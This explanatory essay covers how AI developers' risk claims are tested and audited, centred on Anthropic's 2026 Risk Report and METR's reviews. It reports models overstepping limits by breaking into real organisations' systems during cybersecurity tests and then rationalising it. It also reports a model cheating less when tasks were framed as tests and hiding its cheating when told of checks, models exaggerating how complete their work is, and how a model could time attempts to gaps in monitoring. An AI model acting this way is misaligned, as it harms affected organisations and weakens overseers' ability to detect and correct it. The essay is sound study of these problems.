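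Most AI checkers have no such proof, so someone has to measure how well they work. A developer can give the checker a mix of correct answers and answers with planted mistakes, then count how many mistakes it finds and how many correct answers it wrongly flags. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who handed much of their analysis to unreliable AI agents, could have used this method to estimate how much the agents missed. The result applies only to the kinds of mistakes the developer planted, so a checker that finds 95% of those may still miss most mistakes of other kinds.

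## From test results to the claim that risk is low

A developer that judges a whole model must argue from the behaviour it has tested to behaviour it hasn't. Someone who tests an AI checker with planted mistakes faces the same limit. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how large the risks from its models are.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat stronger Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses both heavily for its own work and does not plan to release Model 2. The company assessed the risk that such models might act against people's interests, speed up research dangerously, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

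### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model *misaligned* if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count as misaligned. The argument covers only catastrophic harm through eight routes, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit, and escaping to outside computers.

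Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). For each of these,

expected harm = chance it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the values that go into it. Anthropic gives these in words such as "low" and "unlikely", and supports them with eight claims:

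| Anthropic's claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and concealment |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour, and a judgement about what caused it |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Tests and training experiments, and a judgement that they would have revealed it |
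| Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly judgement |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Tests of monitoring systems, and a judgement about how a model would act |
| Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
| The eight routes cover the dangers well enough | Judgement |
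| Risk from people or models deliberately engineering misalignment is low | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and control it. Anthropic's models did poorly when it tested whether they could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave selectively. Much of the remaining argument depends on this result, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if models can't hide it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models were good at these things.

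In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also conceal them during these tests. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now, partly because readings of the models' internal states support it somewhat. It may not stay true for long, since Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning.

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but judges that they were mostly trying too hard to finish a task and were not pursuing goals of their own. It offers four arguments against the possibility that its models have pervasive misalignment it hasn't detected. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks its training methods are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment. Finally, its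 assessments of the finished models found no pervasive misalignment.

Each of these arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". If the four arguments were independent and each halved the odds of pervasive misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But they are not independent, because the record of earlier models and the assessments of the new ones both assume that Anthropic would have noticed the problem. Both arguments would fail if models could hide it.

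Context-dependent misalignment is easier to miss, and Anthropic is less confident about it. The company argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models can't do this reliably. Mowshowitz found the supporting arguments weak but thought the conclusion was probably right.

The case for safeguards also assumes that a model would need several attempts. Anthropic expects many of those attempts to happen where its monitoring systems would detect them, so that staff could step in. If the monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten attempts, they would catch at least one 97% of the time. But if the model could identify unmonitored places and make its attempts there, the monitors might catch none.

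Anthropic has measured parts of this system. One monitor checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage.

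Mowshowitz doubts that safeguards would be even "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if misalignment were both pervasive and unknown, because Anthropic would already have failed to detect it. He also rejects the claim that the eight routes are enough, because ruling out the dangers a company has thought of is little evidence against the ones it hasn't.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. It raised the rating because it had become less certain of its arguments, partly after several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during tests. It thought the arguments probably still supported "very low", and it did not find that any quantity in its formula had risen enough to require the change.

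Mowshowitz also noticed that the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone, which Anthropic rates as "low", so "very low" would not fit. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Neither he nor Anthropic attaches probabilities to these words, so it's hard to tell how much they disagree.

Anthropic has had trouble applying the labels consistently. In April, it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen while the label stayed the same. The system card for Mythos 5 at first described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, seven weeks before it raised the rating to "low". If the company published a probability range for each label, readers could tell whether a new label meant a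 large or small change in risk.

A detailed argument can also leave a reader more worried than a rating alone would. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But he had expected stronger arguments from a company with so much information, and became somewhat less confident that the risk was low.

### When models outgrow a test

Anthropic kept its "low" risk rating for automated research, but with less confidence. The danger is that AI could speed up AI development, and each improvement could then speed up the next. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI helped.

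ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the lower confidence to *saturation* in the company's best task-based tests. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement. This creates a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer uses 20 research tasks to judge whether a model could replace its researchers. A model that completes only five is clearly not ready. A model that completes all 20 may be ready, or it may still fail at parts of the job that the tasks leave out. The perfect score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer has lost its evidence that the model is not.

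Anthropic therefore built a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is well short of that, but the 85% figure is a judgement, since no such model exists to test. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. How fast the models are improving at research therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

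The company also has to estimate how much faster its staff are working. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, and the company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. METR's trial with experienced programmers showed that such estimates can be far off. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models could plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

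### A filter that was not running

The report also revealed a simpler mistake. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the company's exchanges with contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

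Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February report. It has since changed the February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had misjudged where its safeguard was running, and nothing suggests that it was lying. Better tests of the classifier would not have corrected the mistake, because a classifier can perform perfectly in tests and still have no effect on a conversation that never reaches it.

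Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing but runs on only 90% of conversations. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across conversations, about 11% will get through, eleven times the 1% that got through in testing. A developer can look for such gaps by sending harmless trial requests through every route into its models and checking that each one reaches the classifier. This is much easier than testing for hidden misalignment.

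The admission is evidence of Anthropic's honesty, but it is also a reason to ask which of its other safeguards anyone has checked in actual use.

### How much a passed test proves

Much of the measured evidence in a safety argument comes from *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do or tends to do, that did not detect the problem they were designed to detect. The value of this evidence depends on *test sensitivity*, the chance that a test detects a problem when one exists.

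Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, and s the test's sensitivity. If safe models always pass, Bayes' rule gives

probability of danger after a pass = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)]

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and the test has a sensitivity of 80%. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and pass. The test catches 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and misses 20, so 20 of the 920 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2%. With a sensitivity of 30%, the test misses 70 dangerous models, and the probability falls only to about 7%.

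The starting point matters just as much:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a pass, sensitivity 80% | After a pass, sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 8% | 23% |

A developer that starts at 1% and a critic who starts at 30% can therefore reason correctly from the same test results and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Running more tests helps if they miss different things. Passing three independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 30%, would lower the probability that a model is dangerous from the original 10% to about 4%. If any dangerous model that got past one test would also get past the other two, the probability would stay at the 7% reached after the first test.

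Developers usually don't know a test's sensitivity. To measure it, they would need models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way. They can train such models deliberately, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic's models misbehaved in obvious ways. A test that catches all of them might still miss a subtler problem that arose by accident.

A reader who doesn't know the test's sensitivity can still make a rough estimate. Someone who thinks 80% and 30% are equally likely should use the average, 55%, which leaves a probability of about 5%. The reader shouldn't treat the test as perfect because nobody has measured how often it fails.

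### Why tests miss problems

Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do if they give it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. Small changes can matter a great deal, as the extra line in Moon's prompts did. A criminal who spends weeks trying different approaches could find abilities that testers missed.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a test for political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it. Readings of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state suggested that a model can also detect a test without saying so.

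A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, then gave it coding tasks that invited cheating. When the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often explained in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. Presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference to the model before the special training. When the researchers told the trained model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done.

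If a test would catch 80% of dangerous models, but half of the ones it would catch recognise the test and behave well until it ends, its sensitivity drops to 40%. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous then rises from 2% to 6%. Anthropic argues that this evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but lists as a limitation of its report that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness matters most in the cases testers worry about, because a dangerously misaligned model has more reason than others to behave well when watched.

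A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, with the research organisation Transluce, studied this "user awareness" in August 2026. Some tools, such as Claude Code, show the model the user's email address, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or a member of certain AI organisations, leading models sometimes reported less confidence in their own behaviour, were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reasoned more often.

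*Models Notice Who Is Asking*, from the newsletter highlearningrate (2026), describes tests of 280 identities on four tasks with 24 models. It reports small but statistically significant shifts in the models' responses for famous AI figures, often even when the model never mentioned recognising anyone. The effects varied between models and individuals, so no single correction would remove them.

Signs that the user is a safety researcher can distort a test in either direction. If the model treats a researcher as more trustworthy than a stranger, it may help with requests it would refuse from the stranger, and so look more dangerous than it is. If it is more careful with the researcher, it may look safer than it is. Testers can check for both distortions by repeating some tests under ordinary names, without revealing where they work.

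### When Anthropic was wrong about its own tests

All of this assumes that developers know what test they are running, but in July 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had not known this for some of its cybersecurity tests.

An outside company built exercises in which Claude models were to break into a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Several models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth when it reviewed other records.

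None of the models tried to conceal what they had done. Their actions and written reasoning were in the records, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities, but nobody had read those records closely enough to notice. The fourth incident dated from January and went unnoticed until August. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

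Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It then found a fourth incident in a set of tests it had overlooked, which also had internet access. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

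Anthropic's explanation also turned out to be wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Tim Hua disputed this on the forum LessWrong the same day. He argued that the models had rationalised their actions, and urged Anthropic to inspect their internal states before deciding what they had believed.

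In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic largely adopted this view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the most serious incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. A test using isolated pieces of evidence would have made the model look far more careful than it was during a long task.

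The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was real stopped the model from continuing along its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

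The model said yes 13% of the time when asked during replays whether it might be causing real harm, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, and considers its readings of the model's internal state only weak evidence that the model believed something other than what it wrote.

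The three incidents disclosed in July involved six test runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 similar tests would have only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one such incident. If none occurred, a reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had this flaw should still put it at about 9.6%.

The same kind of behaviour was much easier to find in some situations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had separately given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with deliberate internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic simulated its own most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about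 80% of the time. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, but a handful of runs in that situation would have exposed it.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the simulated version. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. This result could mean that the models are still reckless, or that they correctly recognised that nobody would be hurt. A model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

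The investigation affects two claims in the August report. Anthropic still regards the behaviour as a more severe form of misalignment it already knew about, but says the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be. That weakens the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The case for safeguards also looks more mixed. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor also accepted this.

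Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and monitoring, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has also added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. That exercise should be good at catching a repeat of these incidents, but Anthropic thinks its tests probably have other gaps it has not found.

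## What outside checking has found at each level of access

Outsiders can find gaps that a developer has missed, but only where the developer lets them look. Some can read only the company's published documents, while others can run the model, read internal reports or work inside the company for weeks.

An *audit* is an outside body's examination of a company's claims and practices, using non-public information. It usually involves *verification*, which means establishing whether a particular claim is accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

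| Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly assess one system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
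| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who tests a model over the internet, for example, usually has to take the company's word that customers will get the same model. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out a swap. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

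### What readers can confirm from public documents

Most people have access only to what companies publish. *From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, examined how much of this material an outsider could confirm using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers on six criteria. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

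Outsiders could not check the other 79%, which may still be true. The sample was small, at about five claims per developer, and someone with different criteria would have got a different percentage. The reasons for failure are more informative than the exact figure. Chaudhury found that claims mostly failed because their wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described how it ran a test, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat it.

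**Ambiguous wording.** In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview. On average, they thought it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research asked what this meant in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On one reading, the AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood's writer thought that very unlikely. On a weaker reading, staff might write code four times as fast but wait just as long for their experiments to finish. Anthropic estimated that its overall research progress had less than doubled. Nobody can confirm or refute the productivity claim without knowing which reading is meant.

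**Incomplete descriptions.** A test score depends partly on the set-up, meaning the instructions and software that connect the model to the test. The set-up can affect how much a model remembers from one step to the next, for instance. Suppose one model scores 95% on a reasoning test with a set-up adapted for it and 65% with the standard one, while a rival scores 75% with the standard one. A reader who compared 95% with 75% would conclude that the first model was well ahead, but it is behind when both use the standard set-up.

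Both of the first model's scores are accurate. The adapted set-up may better reflect what a skilled user can get out of the model, while the standard one makes it easier to compare models. But a developer has an incentive to use a set-up that brings out the model's best performance when testing useful abilities, and a poor one when testing dangerous abilities, because that makes the model look safer. A difference of 30 points between set-ups could reverse a reported failure on a test of dangerous abilities, so readers would need to know which set-up the developer used.

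Outsiders can't repeat some tests even when the developer fully describes the method. CoBench, Anthropic's test of how well models diagnose real research problems, puts the model into a snapshot of the company's own code, logs and internal messages, and nobody outside can repeat the test without that material. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 often states guesses it could easily check as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is, but the company quoted none of the examples.

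A developer can fix ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions by writing more carefully, and Chaudhury proposed a disclosure standard to encourage this. Material that a company has good reason to keep secret is a harder problem, because an outsider has to see it privately and report back.

Much of the comparison between companies also relies on public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades developers on what they disclose and how they manage risk, not on how safe their models are. A company could earn a better grade by publishing a clearer policy without changing its models, and one with good private practices could get a poor grade because it publishes little.

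### Testing the model itself

METR, which ran the trials with experienced programmers, also tests models for developers before release. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and could read its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with three tests of its own.

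METR used three tests to assess how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. In one, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had specifically trained its models for tasks like this. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the other two tests, which required more judgement. One involved open-ended research and a written report, and the other reasoning about conceptual arguments.

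METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. METR also suspected that the staff who reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview had overestimated the gain.

METR drafted the summary of these findings, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. Anthropic's chance to edit matters because the finding that the model fell short of experts supported Anthropic's claim that the model was below the company's risk threshold. The summary also contains points Anthropic might have preferred to leave out, such as the suspicion about training. But readers can't compare the draft with the final version, so they have to rely on METR's approval. METR also used one source of information that it couldn't disclose.

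METR tested this model before release but made no finding that it was safe, though readers could easily assume it had. METR explained that it was collecting evidence about research abilities, not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR (2026) gave the same warning about its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and added that it had not assessed whether that model was aligned.

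Testing a model from outside also becomes less informative as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could, and METR could not find a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate long research projects, but it had to base this partly on trends among earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

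Even when METR can measure a model's abilities, the result may be imprecise. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

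These evaluations fit AAL-1 because they covered one model at a time and relied heavily on information from the developer. METR treats them as weaker evidence than a longer look inside the company. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it noted that its observations dated from 23 September and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. The evaluation found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

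### Reading the company's private argument

Testing a model can't show whether the company's overall argument about risk is sound. A reviewer has to read the argument to judge that, preferably including the parts that were *redacted*, or removed, before publication.

METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

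In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker says METR could also request information directly from many parts of the company. METR disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion, as did an internal Anthropic team that reviewed the same evidence. Their agreement makes an error in Anthropic's reasoning less likely. It gives less protection against missing or faulty evidence, because both worked mostly from evidence Anthropic had collected.

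In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. METR added its own measurements of the model, including its time horizon, to Anthropic's evidence. According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of research, METR again found the risk low. METR's concerns included misaligned behaviour that Anthropic might have missed, and evaluation awareness, which could have weakened the company's tests.

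METR has also reviewed a developer's testing methods. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss and of how OpenAI followed them up. Good methods are especially important for models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss, because a developer that later discovers a danger can't take back the copies people already have.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

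METR's May 2026 review was the most critical of the early ones. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. With only the report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed.

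Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey covered too few people, offered answers that were too coarse, and framed its questions poorly. METR's own research, including its 2025 trial with programmers, had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

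Anthropic's summary had also counted one person's blank answer as a "no". Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and nine say no while one doesn't answer. The company can truthfully report that none of the nine who answered said yes. If it reports ten noes, it hides the possibility that the tenth would have said yes, perhaps after seeing the model do something the others had not. Nothing in METR's summary suggests the mistake was deliberate, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion. A reader who saw only the totals could not have noticed it.

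METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. Such a speed-up could also contribute to the danger. Better survey answers would not have fixed this, because the survey was part of an argument about the wrong threshold.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of reports is evidence to the extent that people would have noticed. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model could automate a key field, and a 70% chance that someone would have reported it by May if it could. The lack of reports should then lower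 the 10% to about 3%.

But Anthropic did not have this later evidence when it published its report in February. It reached the right conclusion without enough support. This is worrying because a company could use an equally weak survey to reach the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and more detailed answers. It also recommended reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

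METR published a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In this version, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report.

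In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's August argument about misalignment. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

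Reviewers can use a report like this to check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not to learn facts the company doesn't know. In February, Anthropic had not yet noticed that its biological-weapons filters weren't running on conversations with contractors, so even a reviewer who read the full, unredacted report would have missed the problem. These document reviews therefore belong at AAL-1 too, although they covered more of the company's reasoning than the tests of single models did.

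### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then got much closer to Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

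METR published two reports on 5 November. In the main one, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear goals and answers. METR based it partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

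| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth in the index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Growth in the index under other methods of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in the index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | |

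If the index has grown 1.9 times as fast, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one way of analysing the scores. The overall range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also allows for other ways METR might be wrong. For instance, the models now do so well on many of the benchmarks that further progress is hard to measure.

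METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Lorica and Mowshowitz report much the same central estimate, but they took it from METR, so it is not independent evidence. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. That opening left out METR's wide range and its restriction to well-specified tasks.

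### How access changed the interpretation

Anthropic had interpreted the same index differently in the system card for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It acknowledged that its recent models were above the old trend, but thought Mythos Preview had caused a single jump, after which progress had continued at the old pace.

A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look alike at first. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year. After one year, a one-time jump of 10 extra points and a doubling of the pace would both give a total gain of 20 points. After two years, the total would be 30 points with the jump and 40 with the doubled pace. Researchers therefore need data from later models to tell the two apart.

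Outside readers couldn't settle this from the public data. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, a difference of about 2.5 points, while the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was nearly 11 points wide. METR could also use scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores rule out the single-jump explanation. The new data raised the estimated growth rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old one. That change is modest, and the 1.4 from other developers' models is a reason for some caution about it, but METR had evidence from the unreleased models that no outside reader had.

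METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz reports. They were therefore probably not just looking for evidence of what they already believed.

### The warning threshold

Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

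These estimates put Anthropic very close to the threshold. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would become about 1.2 to 2.6. The true figure may be somewhat higher because Anthropic defined the threshold relative to the pace before AI helped, and AI was already helping somewhat in METR's comparison period.

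In the second report, which reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research, METR said only that it was "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold. But Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings, as saying that the threshold "has already been crossed".

AI could cross the threshold without being able to do research on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon be able to.

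### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also had access to the private version of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with what the company wrote privately. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

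METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so an inspector who compared the two would not have found a lie. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. A reader who knew only that the figure was between 1 and 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5. Three years of research would take two years at that speed, but about a year and a half at 1.97.

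The omission mattered because 2 was also the warning threshold. "Below the threshold" is much less reassuring if the company thinks it may already be above it than if it is far below. In the September system card, Anthropic again reported that it did not observe a sustained doubling due to AI, but acknowledged that its indicators lagged behind events, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

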